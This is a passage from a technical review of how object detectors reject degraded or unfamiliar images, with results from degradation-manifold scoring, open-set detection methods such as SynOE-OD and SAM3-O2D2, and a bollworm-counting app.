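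Compared with the clean-image threshold, the adapted thresholds raised recall from 51% to 57%, but precision fell from 89% to 80% and false boxes per image rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Averaged over all conditions, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.641 to 0.660, close to the 0.662 possible with the best fixed threshold for each condition. Much of this gain needs no extra network, because a single threshold of 0.175 for all images reached 0.654. The predictions were also least reliable in conditions unlike those in training, which is when image rejection matters most.

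When detections have low confidence scores, lowering the confidence threshold can keep them, whereas rejecting the image discards them all. Suppose a detector correctly finds three people in a pixelated photograph, each with a confidence of 0.12. A confidence threshold of 0.05 keeps all three boxes. But the mean uncertainty of the top three detections is 0.88, so an image-level uncertainty threshold of 0.5 rejects the photograph and discards all three correct boxes.

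## Blurred, noisy and bad-weather images

Degradation, such as poor focus or heavy fog, makes the objects in an image harder to detect but does not change the objects themselves. A system that recognised degraded images could reject them or lower its confidence threshold. Mean top-3 uncertainty (the average of one minus confidence over the three most confident boxes) rises with degradation but is a weak indicator of whether any single image is degraded. Scores based on the detector's internal features work much better if their training includes degraded images.

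### Accuracy and uncertainty at each severity

Researchers usually study degradation with a standard set of artificial corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, and the boxes drawn on the clean image still serve as the correct answers. Oksuz and colleagues used 15 corruptions, picked one at random for each image and applied it at severities 1, 3 and 5. On COCO's validation images, their detectors had these average precisions (AP), in per cent:

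| Detector | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 39.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 | 10.8 |
| ATSS | 42.8 | 33.9 | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.3 | 36.2 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

Faster R-CNN loses about a fifth of its AP at severity 1, half at severity 3 and nearly three quarters at severity 5. Deformable DETR loses almost the same proportions, so its lead over Faster R-CNN shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.4.

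Most of the extra errors on corrupted images are missed objects. With image rejection and class thresholds in place, the general Faster R-CNN missed 52.3% of objects in the clean test images and 72.4% in the corrupted copies. Some of this increase comes from rejected images. The share of false boxes rose only from 48.5% to 52.2%, and correct boxes fitted their objects almost as well as on the clean images.

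*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes the same pattern in a drone detector. As fog reduces the contrast between a drone and the sky, the confidence score falls below the threshold and the box disappears. The remaining correct boxes overlap their drones by about 0.75 on average at every fog density. The largest losses occur between light and moderate fog, so a test that compares only clear skies with dense fog would not show how early the detector starts to fail.

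Image-level uncertainty also rises with the severity of the corruption. Oksuz and colleagues grouped images into ten bands by uncertainty and showed that AP falls as uncertainty rises. Clean images of known objects were concentrated in the low bands and unfamiliar images in the high ones, while the corrupted copies moved into higher bands as severity increased. The driving detectors gave the same result, and they concluded that the uncertainties were reliable.

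### Telling degraded images from clean ones

Becker and colleagues tested whether such scores can identify individual degraded images by comparing clean COCO validation images with copies corrupted at all five severity levels.

They computed top-3 uncertainties for nine detectors that predict box variances, using five measures for each. They also tested general feature-space methods, which compare a detector's internal features with those of clean training images, and several measures of image quality. The table gives a selection of the AUROCs, in per cent:

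| Score | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 box variance (trace), RetinaNet | 52.6 | 57.1 | 65.4 |
| Top-3 one minus confidence, RetinaNet | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| Top-3 class entropy, Faster R-CNN | 54.7 | 62.8 | 77.6 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 65.9 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| Activation histograms | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| BRISQUE, an image-quality score from 2012 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
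| Degradation manifold, YOLOv10 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |

The degradation manifold is Becker and colleagues' own method. Among the 45 combinations of detector and top-3 measure, the best reached 57.5% at severity 1, barely better than guessing. At severity 5, the best reached 77.7%.

The results look worse at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, RetinaNet's confidence-based score also accepts 90% of degraded images at severity 1 and 53% at severity 5. Activation histograms accept 89% and 40%, and the degradation manifold accepts 26% and 9%.

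### A rising average without separation

These results are compatible with the 2023 histograms, because degradation can raise the average uncertainty while the values for clean and degraded images still overlap heavily. Suppose the uncertainties of clean images follow a bell curve with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If degradation shifts the whole curve up by 0.03, the AUROC is only 54%, while a shift of 0.21 gives 77%. With tens of thousands of images, even the smaller shift would be clear in the averages.

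The overlap arises because uncertainty also depends on what the image shows. The clean portrait of a single dog, for example, had a mean top-3 uncertainty of 0.62. If fog lowers the scores of three cars in a street from 0.95 to 0.60 each, the uncertainty rises from 0.05 to 0.40, which is still below the portrait's. Any threshold that accepts the portrait also accepts the foggy street.

Heavy degradation can also remove the boxes the score depends on. Becker and colleagues point out that every score computed from a detector's output depends on the detector still finding stable candidate objects. When dense fog hides the cars, the uncertainty is therefore about the same as on a clear, empty road.

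Box variances are even less useful, probably because the remaining boxes are on objects that are still easy to see. In one version of DETR, the AUROC of the determinant fell from 46% at severity 1 to 32% at severity 5. Both values are below 50%, so the predicted box positions were usually *more* certain on the degraded images.

### Measuring the distance from clean images

The degradation manifold method adds a small network to the detector, which turns the detector's internal features, rather than its boxes, into one vector per image. The network is meant to give images with similar degradation similar vectors, whatever the images show.

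For YOLOv10, the small network takes features from six layers. Early layers respond to fine detail, which noise and blur change first. Severe degradation also affects the later layers. The network condenses each layer's features into a short vector, giving more weight to some parts of the image than others. It then joins the six vectors and maps the result to a vector of length 1, the embedding.

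Becker and colleagues train the network contrastively, using pairs of images that should have similar embeddings and pairs that should not. They take two different clean photographs and apply the same random sequence of degradations to both, such as motion blur followed by compression. Each sequence includes at most one degradation from each group, such as blur, noise, compression or colour distortion. The two degraded photographs form a matching pair, and the other images in the batch serve as non-matching examples.

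For one image, the training loss is

*L* = −log [exp(*s*/τ) / (exp(*s*/τ) + Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ))]

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the image and its partner, and each *s*ₖ is its similarity to a non-matching image. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If τ = 0.5, *s* = 0.9, and two non-matching images have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.50. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.34. Because the partners have different content and share only their degradation, the network can reduce the loss only by encoding the degradation.

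Becker and colleagues also add examples that are deliberately hard to tell apart. They crop the middle of a degraded image, enlarge it to full size and treat the result as non-matching. The crop shows much of the same content with less detail, so the network has to learn small differences in sharpness.

Halfway through training, they compute the average embedding of clean images, which they call the pristine prototype, and keep updating it from then on. The score for a new image is the cosine distance to this prototype:

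distance = 1 − cosine similarity

In a simplified example with two-number embeddings, the prototype is (1, 0). A slightly blurred image at (0.96, 0.28) has a cosine distance of 0.04 from the prototype, and a badly blurred one at (0.60, 0.80) has a distance of 0.40.

The last step is to set a threshold using clean validation images, for example so that 95% of them pass. This requires no examples of detector failures, but Becker and colleagues warn that a different camera may need a new threshold.

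The detector stays unchanged. Adding the small network increases the model's processing time from 4.87 to 5.54 milliseconds per image. Becker and colleagues also tried training one network for both tasks, but this made the detections less accurate. Blur should affect a good detector's output as little as possible, but it has to change the degradation score.

Even this method has trouble with some mild degradations. At severity 1, its AUROC was above 98% for 13 of the 19 individual corruption types but about 55% for spatter and brightness changes. For the mixed images at severity 1, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the degraded ones would also reject 57% of the clean ones.

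### How much comes from training on degraded images

The comparison favours the degradation manifold because its training includes artificially degraded images. The detectors behind the top-3 scores had ordinary training, and the general feature-space methods were trained only on clean images. The training and test corruptions are not identical, but both include blur, noise, compression and pixelation.

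Becker and colleagues ran two controls that help separate the effect of training on degraded images from that of the contrastive method. First, they measured the distance from clean images using the detector's original features from six layers, without any training on degradation. The AUROC was 63.6% at severity 1 and 80.4% at severity 5. Second, they trained an ordinary classifier to label images as clean or degraded, using the same detector features and degraded training images as the manifold. Its AUROC was 85.4% at severity 1 and 90.2% at severity 5.

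At severity 1, the classifier thus improves on the original features by about 22 points, compared with the manifold's 25. At severity 5, it improves on them by 10 points, compared with 17. Most of the manifold's advantage on slightly degraded images therefore seems to come from training on degraded examples. The contrastive method adds more at high severity, but this depends on the enlarged crops. Without them, the manifold's AUROC at severity 5 drops from 97.1% to 91.5%, close to the classifier's.

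The BRISQUE result is also a reason not to credit the detector's features alone. BRISQUE uses only pixel statistics and nothing from the detector, yet at severity 1 it beats every top-3 score and every general feature-space method in the comparison. An engineer trying to detect poor image quality should try a simple quality measure before adapting a method made for unfamiliar objects.

### When a degraded image should be accepted

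The two studies also differ on how a system should handle mildly degraded images. In the 2023 task, a detector should accept images at severities 1 and 3, and rejecting one counts as an error. At severity 5, it may accept or reject an image, because some cars or birds are no longer visible. Becker and colleagues hold that a system should flag every degraded image, even at severity 1.

With a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, the degradation manifold rejects about 74% of images at severity 1 and 79% at severity 3. Becker and colleagues' test counts these rejections as correct, but the 2023 task would count them as errors. Rejecting most images at severity 1 would discard many correct detections from a detector like Faster R-CNN, which keeps 78% of its AP at that severity.

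A looser threshold would not reliably fix this, because the distance from clean images doesn't always increase with severity. The average distance rose at every severity step for only five of the 19 corruption types, and for Gaussian noise and defocus blur it tended to decrease from severity 1 to severity 5. A threshold loose enough to accept slight noise could therefore accept severe noise too.

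The score is still related to the detector's accuracy. For 24 types of degradation at five severities, Becker and colleagues compared how well the manifold separated degraded images from clean ones with how much AP the detector lost. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The ordinary correlation was only 0.41, because the AUROC is already near 100% for many degradations that harm the detector to very different degrees. Both figures come from whole sets of images, so they do not establish that the score can predict errors on a single image. Becker and colleagues describe the score as a warning signal, not a calibrated predictor of failure.

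The type of image corruption is also a poor predictor of its effect on a detector. In their study of confidence thresholds, Becker and colleagues found that two corruptions of the same type, such as two kinds of blur, were only slightly more likely to affect a detector in the same way than two of different types.

A more direct approach is to predict the detector's errors. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a network to predict whether the detector YOLOv8 would miss at least one person in an image. The network maps YOLOv8's features and those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, to two vectors, and treats a large angle between them as a sign of a likely miss. On ordinary COCO images, its AUROC for predicting misses was 92.9%, while three general feature-space methods scored between 52% and 54%. The comparison is uneven because only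 the new network learned from labelled failures. The network may also have scored well partly by recognising crowds, since one missed person is enough to mark an image as a failure.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the network on real photographs of rain, snow and fog. Without any rejection, YOLOv8 found 66.1% of the people in them, slightly more than the 64.3% it found in ordinary COCO images. The detector therefore does not always miss more people in bad weather, perhaps because the people in these photographs were easier to see for other reasons. A system that rejected every bad-weather image would discard many that the detector handles normally.

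Rejecting images with a network trained on failures raised the share of people found in the accepted weather photographs to 71.4%, compared with 68.3% for a nearest-neighbour method. On ordinary COCO images, the same network raised the share from 64.3% to 84.5%. Training on failures therefore helped much less when conditions changed.

A system can also respond to a degraded image in ways other than rejecting it. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) found that a pedestrian detector missed more people as image quality fell, but the boxes it drew were usually correct. Combining the detector with an image-quality monitor reduced the number of missed pedestrians in poor images but added more false boxes.

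Lowering the confidence threshold works better for some degradations than others. In the threshold study by Becker and colleagues, adapting the threshold to each image raised the F1 score by 0.068 for glass blur and 0.056 for pixelation, but lowered it by 0.004 for artificial fog. A lower threshold can recover an object only if the detector still draws a box around it with a usable confidence score.

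### Other cameras and real weather

Becker and colleagues tested the degradation manifold, without retraining it, on five other datasets of street scenes and aerial images, some taken by drones. The AUROC ranged from 83% to 95% at severity 1 and from 97% to almost 100% at severity 5. The supplement names KITTI, a set of driving scenes, as absent from training, so the AUROC of 94.2% on KITTI at severity 1 is the clearest evidence that the method works on new scenes.

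Each of these tests used clean and artificially degraded images from the same dataset. The tests measure whether the score ranks degraded images above clean ones from that dataset, but not whether a threshold set on COCO would still accept 95% of clean images from another camera.

Real weather is harder. Becker and colleagues compared images taken in normal conditions with images taken in snow, fog and rain, using three driving datasets. They trained one version of the method without weather effects and another with artificial ones. The AUROCs were as follows, in per cent:

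| Dataset | Weather | No weather in training | Artificial weather in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog | dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog | heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| BDD100K | heavy rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL | heavy snow | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | heavy rain | 64.2 | 81.3 |
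| DSERT-RoLL | light snow | 51.3 | 81.0 |
| DSERT-RoLL | light rain | 60.3 | 77.6 |

Training with artificial weather helped in every case, but it added 24 points for rain in BDD100K and only three for snow in Seeing Through Fog. On light snow, the version trained without it did no better than guessing.

For comparison, the AUROC for artificial fog on COCO images was 98.7% even at the lowest severity. One likely reason for the gap is that artificial fog is added to the same photograph, while real foggy and clear images come from different places and times and so also vary in light and scenery.

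Performance in everyday use may be lower than most of the results in the table. For rain in Seeing Through Fog and BDD100K, Becker and colleagues removed ambiguous images by hand, such as those with a wet road but no visible rain. A deployed system would also have to handle these images, which are harder to classify, judging by the results for light rain and snow.

### Sharp images of unfamiliar objects

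The degradation manifold is trained to ignore image content, which makes it unsuitable for finding unfamiliar objects. Clean images from different datasets have similar embeddings, even when they show very different scenes. A sharp photograph of a flock of sheep on a road should therefore lie close to the prototype, and the system would accept it. Becker and colleagues state that their method does not address semantic shift.

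Mean top-3 uncertainty, by contrast, is better at detecting images without known objects (AUROC about 94%) than the most severely degraded images (at most 78%). General feature-space methods respond to both kinds of change, so their warnings are hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues note that such methods may flag a clean image of a new scene but accept a degraded image of a familiar one.

An engineer could run both scores and reject an image if either exceeds its threshold. This increases false alarms. If each score wrongly rejects 5% of clean, familiar images and the errors are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. But the system can report which score caused the rejection. If only the distance from clean images is high, the system could take another picture or lower the confidence threshold. If only the mean top-3 uncertainty is high, the image is probably sharp, and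 a person could check whether it shows something unfamiliar or an empty scene.

Using both scores together would still miss the moose in a sharp photograph of three cars and a moose, because the image is clean and the detector produces high-confidence boxes for the cars.

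## One unfamiliar object among familiar ones

Suppose the detector has no class for moose and gives each car in the photograph of three cars and a moose a confidence of 0.95. The mean top-3 uncertainty is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.05, so any sensible image threshold accepts the image. The moose does not enter the calculation, so the score would be the same if a mattress or nothing at all were in its place.

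A box on the moose cannot raise the image's uncertainty. If the detector labels the moose "horse" at 0.98, that box displaces a car from the top three and the uncertainty drops to 0.04. If the detector instead finds only one car at 0.95 and makes two weak guesses at 0.10 each, the uncertainty is 0.62. Replacing one of those guesses with a "horse" box at 0.70 lowers it to 0.42. A system with an image threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject the street without the moose but accept it when the moose is there.

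Oksuz and colleagues did not design the score for such scenes, since their unfamiliar images contained no known objects. But on a road, most unknown objects will appear alongside known ones.

### A wrong label or no box

The detector can wrongly give the moose the label of a known class. The program that uses the output then has the correct location but the wrong label, and may predict the animal's movement badly.

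The detector can also draw no box on the moose, or draw one whose confidence score is too low to pass the threshold. The output then lists three cars, as it would without the moose.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing boxes to training, where a detector learns to treat unlabelled objects as background. Two-step detectors such as Faster R-CNN can miss an unknown object before classification. Inkawhich (2024) points out in *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* that an unknown object without a confident proposal never reaches the classifier.

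One of Ilyas and colleagues' baselines gives an idea of how common each loss is. They trained an ordinary detector on seven traffic classes and counted how many unknown objects got a box with any label. The share was 61% in RoadAnomaly (photographs from the web, including flocks of sheep), 29% in LostAndFound (obstacles on real roads) and 25% in RoadObstacle (mostly small objects). All of these labels were wrong, because the unknown objects belonged to none of the seven classes. So wrong labels were more common than missing boxes in RoadAnomaly, but less common in the other two datasets.

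### Elephants labelled "cow"

Researchers first focused on wrong labels. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020), Dhamija, Günther and colleagues proposed the first test protocol for open-set detection. They trained detectors on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC and ran them on photographs of other things, such as elephants, clocks and wrenches. In their opening example, Faster R-CNN labelled an elephant "cow" with a confidence of 0.96, too high for any ordinary threshold to remove, and "horse" with 0.93. RetinaNet, another common detector, labelled it "cow" with 0.77.

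Their explanation is that the background class can never be complete. A training set can include grass, sky and some unlabelled objects, but not every kind of object, so there is no reason to expect a detector to reject the kinds it has never seen. They also named the case where known and unknown objects share an image "mixed unknown".

The detector's design made some difference. Faster R-CNN has an explicit background class. RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each known class, and YOLO detectors first estimate whether a region contains any known object. Dhamija and colleagues found that YOLO's estimate was also high for many unknown objects. According to *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022), detectors with a background class did better in the 2020 experiments.

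To measure the damage, Dhamija and colleagues introduced the wilderness impact, which compares a detector's precision before and after unknown objects join the test. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) writes it as

*WI* = *P*(known) / *P*(known and unknown) − 1

and takes both precisions at a recall of 0.8. Suppose a detector returns 80 correct and 20 false boxes on images of known objects, a precision of 0.80. If the unknown objects add 25 false boxes, precision falls to 80/125 = 0.64 and the wilderness impact is 0.25. In other words, the unknown objects caused one extra false box for every four the detector had already drawn.

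If a detector draws no box around a moose, its precision doesn't change, so a detector that missed every unknown object would get a perfect score of zero. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) therefore adds precision and recall for the unknown objects.

A simpler measure, the absolute open-set error, counts the unknown objects that get a known label. On one mixture of Pascal VOC and COCO photographs, Han and colleagues counted 15,118 such errors for Faster R-CNN. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.1 reduced the count to 11,941, so about a fifth of the errors came from low-scoring boxes that most practical systems would discard. The wilderness impact got slightly worse, presumably because these boxes hardly affect precision at a fixed recall.

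### Running the detector 42 times

Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) had already offered a remedy for wrong labels in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*. They left dropout on after training and passed every image through the detector SSD up to 42 times. In one example, the number of boxes rose from 9 after a single pass to 393 after 42.

The method then groups boxes whose shared area is at least 95% of the total area they cover. This turned the 393 boxes into 29 groups. A looser limit of 80% merged boxes from neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. For each group, the method averages the class probabilities, computes the entropy of the average, and rejects the group if the entropy is above a threshold.

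As with a deep ensemble, averaging the passes raises the entropy of an unstable label. Suppose half the passes give the moose 0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for "cow", and the other half give the reverse. Each pass has an entropy of 0.33, but the average is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69. A car that gets 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "truck" in every pass stays at 0.33, so an entropy threshold of 0.5 removes the moose's false label and keeps the car.

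Miller and colleagues tested this on 30,000 computer-generated images of indoor scenes with 182 kinds of object, 100 of which the detector had not been trained to detect. At the same precision as ordinary SSD, recall rose from 16.5% to about 29%. At the same recall, they report a 15.1% increase in precision.

The number of unknown objects given a known label depends on the threshold, and choosing the threshold for the best F1 score can increase it. Ordinary SSD made 18,331 such errors at an F1 score of 0.220. With ten passes and a threshold chosen to give the same F1 score, the errors fell to 8,225. With 42 passes and the threshold that gave the best F1 score, 0.309, they rose to 32,034 because the system kept more boxes of every kind.

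An entropy threshold on a single ordinary pass cut the errors to 12,638 without extra computation, but it can also discard correct boxes. In a photograph from the researchers' campus, SSD correctly drew two "person" boxes around a person but labelled a drinks shelf "refrigerator" four times. The entropy threshold deleted both "person" boxes and kept two of the "refrigerator" boxes. With dropout sampling, the same threshold kept one "person" box and removed all four "refrigerator" boxes.

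Each pass took 0.05 seconds, so ten passes take 0.5 seconds and 42 take 2.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres in 2.1 seconds. Miller and colleagues suggest repeating only the layers after the first dropout layer, which would save much of that time.

Later results are less encouraging. In Han and colleagues' comparison, dropout sampling left 12,868 errors, more than the higher confidence threshold did, though it lowered the wilderness impact by about 8%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Object Detection through Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation*, tried dropout on Faster R-CNN with COCO as the unfamiliar data. It made almost no difference: AUROC was 53% with dropout and 51% without it for a driving detector, and 57% and 58% for a Pascal VOC detector. The baselines without dropout are well below those Du and colleagues reported on the same benchmark, so the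 scoring probably differs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also note that most modern networks no longer contain dropout layers, which makes the method hard to apply.

### Painting unknown objects into street scenes

Dropout sampling can withdraw a false label, but its test was not designed to detect a moose that the detector misses. To catch the moose, the detector has to be trained to draw boxes around unfamiliar objects. Han and colleagues added an "unknown" class to Faster R-CNN without training it on any unknown objects, and reached an average precision of 15% on that class. Ilyas and colleagues also added a class in their method, SynOE-OD, but trained it on artificial examples.

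They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90, including penguins and vacuum cleaners. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint these objects into real street photographs, either over a known object or on a free stretch of road. The training images therefore show known and unknown objects side by side. VOS cannot produce such images because it generates its outliers in feature space.

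The generator sometimes paints another car when told to replace a car with a penguin, and labeling that car "unknown" would teach the detector to misjudge real cars. Ilyas and colleagues therefore check every painted region with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in words. If it finds a penguin, they tighten the box around it. If it finds a car, they restore the original photograph, and if it finds neither, they drop the box. This check restored 1,307 cars and raised the average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

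The main training set had 10,702 images with 82,197 real objects and 15,604 painted ones. Ilyas and colleagues used it to train a detector with "unknown" as an eighth class alongside the seven traffic classes. They compared this detector with VOS and with the ordinary detector, for which every box counted as a find. The table gives the share of unknown objects each method found and its number of false boxes.

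| Images | Ordinary detector | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5%, 144 false | 2.9%, 17 false | 85.2%, 471 false |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9%, 6,772 false | 39.8%, 2,359 false | 57.3%, 1,222 false |
| LostAndFound | 28.7%, 3,932 false | 17.3%, 921 false | 64.6%, 2,565 false |

On RoadObstacle, SynOE-OD helps mostly by drawing boxes that the ordinary detector misses. It finds 85% of the objects, while the ordinary detector drew a box on only 25%. On RoadAnomaly, it finds slightly fewer objects than the ordinary detector, so it helps there by labeling them "unknown" instead of, say, "pedestrian". The ordinary detector's false boxes probably include many correct boxes on cars, because the comparison treated every box as a report of an unknown object. VOS finds very little, since its training affects how the detector classifies a box but not whether it proposes one.

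About half of SynOE-OD's "unknown" boxes on RoadObstacle were correct, a third on LostAndFound, and a quarter on RoadAnomaly. A car that braked hard for every "unknown" box would be a hazard. RoadAnomaly is difficult partly because its animals stand in dense groups, while the training images had at most three painted objects each.

The detector's average precision on the known classes also fell slightly, from 40.8% to 38.8%. The largest losses were for bicycles (3.5 points) and trailers (3.2), which are rare and which the generator often painted over. Cars lost 1.2 points. Using a quarter of the painted objects kept most of the benefit and lowered average precision by only 0.4 points.

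The detector may simply have learned the 90 objects on the list, 20 of which also appear in the test images. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and trained again. Results for one detector fell by at most 1.5 points, and by less than one point when they instead removed 20 objects that appear in none of the tests. For a second detector, results on LostAndFound fell by about four points whichever group they removed. The list's variety therefore seems to matter more than whether it contains the objects in the test images.

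A related doubt is that the detector, like RT-DETR on the cleaned benchmark, had already learned COCO's classes, including sheep, so some of the animals were not new to it. But prior training alone can't explain the results, because the same detector had an average precision on RoadObstacle of 49% with painted objects and 12% without them.

### Checking each label with a second model

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) leaves the detector as it is and checks its labels with SAM 3, a general model that finds whatever a short phrase names. If the detector reports three cars and a horse, the system prompts SAM 3 with "car" and then with "horse". It accepts a box if SAM 3 finds the same class in roughly the same place with enough confidence, and flags the box otherwise. If the detector labels an elephant "cow" and SAM 3 finds no cow there, the label is probably wrong.

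The required overlap is only 20%, but it matters in mixed scenes. If the detector labels the moose "car", SAM 3 will find the cars in the image, and without an overlap rule any of them would confirm the false label.

On reduced versions of the VOS benchmark's image sets, the method had an AUROC of 95% to 98%. Görnhardt and colleagues also ran a test closer to the street with the moose. They ran a detector trained on Pascal VOC's 20 classes on the full COCO validation set, where known and unknown objects appear together. Correctly labeled boxes on known objects counted as familiar, and boxes on objects of other classes counted as unfamiliar. The method had an AUROC of 94.1% and an FPR95 of 16%. RONIN, an earlier method that repaints each object according to its label and compares the result with the original, had an FPR95 of 51%.

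The mixed test leaves out every box that matches no labelled object and every object without a box, so it measures only the repair of wrong labels.

Görnhardt and colleagues examined the errors using Pascal VOC as the familiar data and COCO as the unfamiliar data. The method flagged 5% of boxes on familiar images, and almost all of these were the detector's own mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box on nothing. SAM 3 failed to confirm a real object in only 0.27% of cases. The flag is therefore better read as a sign of a doubtful label than of an unknown object. But SAM 3 also wrongly agreed when the detector labelled a pineapple "potted plant", so a second model helps little when it makes the same mistake as the detector.

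The check works less well on small or dark objects, such as a moose far down an unlit road. The AUROC was 98.3% for large objects and 90.8% for small ones, and about three points lower for dark objects than for bright ones.

The check takes about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre processor, and most of that time is spent on a step that runs once per image. This is much faster than 42 passes, but still slow for a moving car.

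In 37% to 76% of the benchmark's unfamiliar images, depending on the detector and the image set, the detector reported no object, so SAM 3 had no box to check. No second model that only checks existing boxes can recover an object the detector missed. Prompting SAM 3 for every possible object would avoid this, but nobody can list them all in advance, and generic prompts work less well. In a comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, an open-vocabulary method using several generic prompts had an average precision of 23% on RoadAnomaly, compared with 29% for the best version of their detector, SynOE-OD.

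### What happens to the three cars

Suppose some image score did react to the moose and the system rejected every frame that showed it. If the moose stays in view for three seconds at 30 frames per second, the system discards 270 correct detections of the three cars in view, while a car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres. One of the vehicles ahead may brake during that time, quite possibly because of the moose, and its detections would be among those discarded.

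Rejection is safe here only if something else can take over, such as radar or an attentive driver. An emergency stop is a weaker fallback, since a sudden stop in traffic has its own dangers and many alarms would be false. If one "unknown" box from SynOE-OD were enough to reject a frame, roughly half of the boxes triggering rejection would be false on RoadObstacle and about three quarters on RoadAnomaly.

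A flagged unknown object is evidence about the whole scene, because box-level methods miss many unknown objects. If one sheep is flagged, ten more may be standing next to it without a box. This is a reasonable argument for warning that the list of objects may be incomplete, but a system can give that warning and still keep the car detections. Discarding them makes sense only if the unknown object also casts doubt on them, which a moose at the roadside normally doesn't do.

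A box-level flag therefore fits when the image is sharp, the problem is confined to one region, and the program that receives the boxes can act on "unknown object here", such as by keeping its distance. To cover both losses, the detector has to propose boxes for unknown objects, as SynOE-OD does. A check like SAM3-O2D2 is enough if the only danger is a false report, as in software that searches a photo library for horses.

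Rejecting the whole image makes sense when none of its detections are reliable, as in dense fog, or when the system has to judge the scene as a whole. For example, correctly identifying three cars doesn't help a program decide whether a street is clear if it can't identify the fourth object.

A vehicle needs to check both the whole image and the single boxes in it. It could first use a measure of degradation to check whether the image is readable, then flag single boxes in the images that pass. If it also uses mean top-3 uncertainty, the engineer has to leave the "unknown" class out of the calculation. Otherwise, three sheep each flagged as "unknown" with a confidence of 0.90 would give the image an uncertainty of 0.10, and the system would treat the scene as familiar.

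## Rejection judged by the errors that remain: counting, archive pages and runways

A farmer who photographs trapped moths needs a correct count, whether or not the photograph resembles the training data. For such a user, image rejection works if the system makes few errors on the photographs it accepts and does not reject too many good ones. Researchers have judged rejection this way for an app that counts cotton pests, software that finds the pages in scans of medieval books, and a runway detector for landing aircraft.

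### Counting moths on a sheet of paper

Bollworms are larvae that bore into cotton bolls and ruin them. Indian farmers hang traps with a lure for the adult male moths and use the catch to decide whether to spray. Spraying too early can kill useful insects, and spraying too late may waste money. Wadhwani AI, an Indian research institute, built a phone app that advises farmers on whether to spray. The user empties the trap onto a white sheet of paper and photographs it, a detector draws a box around each moth, and the app bases its advice on the number of boxes. According to Wadhwani AI, over 6,000 farmers in ten states used the app between June and December 2021.

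In *A Case for Rejection in Low Resource ML Deployment*, White, Madaan and colleagues (2022) proposed a rule for rejecting photographs in which the detector is likely to miscount objects. The system ignores every box with a confidence score below one threshold, takes the median of the remaining scores, and accepts the photograph only if this median exceeds a second threshold.

Suppose the system ignores boxes that score below 0.3 and rejects photographs whose remaining boxes have a median score below 0.6. In a photograph with scores of 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.12, it ignores the last box. The median of the other four is 0.845, so the app reports four moths. In a photograph with scores of 0.90, 0.52, 0.44, 0.41 and 0.35, the system keeps all five boxes but rejects the photograph because their median is 0.44. The same photograph would pass an image threshold of 0.5 on mean top-3 uncertainty,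 which is 0.38. The median suits counting better because the count depends on every box, and in a photograph of twenty moths we can infer little about the other seventeen boxes from the three most confident ones.

White and colleagues estimated the most that rejection could achieve by considering an oracle that drops the 10% of photographs with the worst results. It would have improved the results for the 2020 season by almost 66%, so a small share of the photographs accounts for most of the error. The median rule has to find those photographs without the true counts that the oracle uses.

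White and colleagues set both levels on photographs from past seasons, and the rule worked less well in new seasons. Moths, traps and users all vary. *BOLLWM* (2023), which describes the image collection, covers 26 farms in Wardha in central India and 44 in Nannilam, about 1,300 kilometres further south, where cotton grows at a different time of year.

An earlier version of the app had the same problem with its ordinary confidence threshold. *Pest Management In Cotton Farms* (Dalmia, White and colleagues, 2020) found that the best threshold was 0.2 for photographs from Wardha and 0.7 for photographs from Nannilam. At 0.7, the app would have missed 49% of the cases that called for spraying in the Wardha validation photographs. In the next Wardha season, a threshold of 0.2 missed 9 of 33 such cases and a threshold of 0.4 missed 22. A small change in the threshold can therefore change the advice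 for many farmers, and the developers learn the right value only after the season's photographs have been collected.

### Empty traps and photographs of something else

The median rule cannot be applied if no box reaches the first level. Wadhwani AI describes recognising photographs without pests as one of the app's biggest challenges. A photograph may contain no pests because the trap is empty or because the user is trying out the app away from the field.

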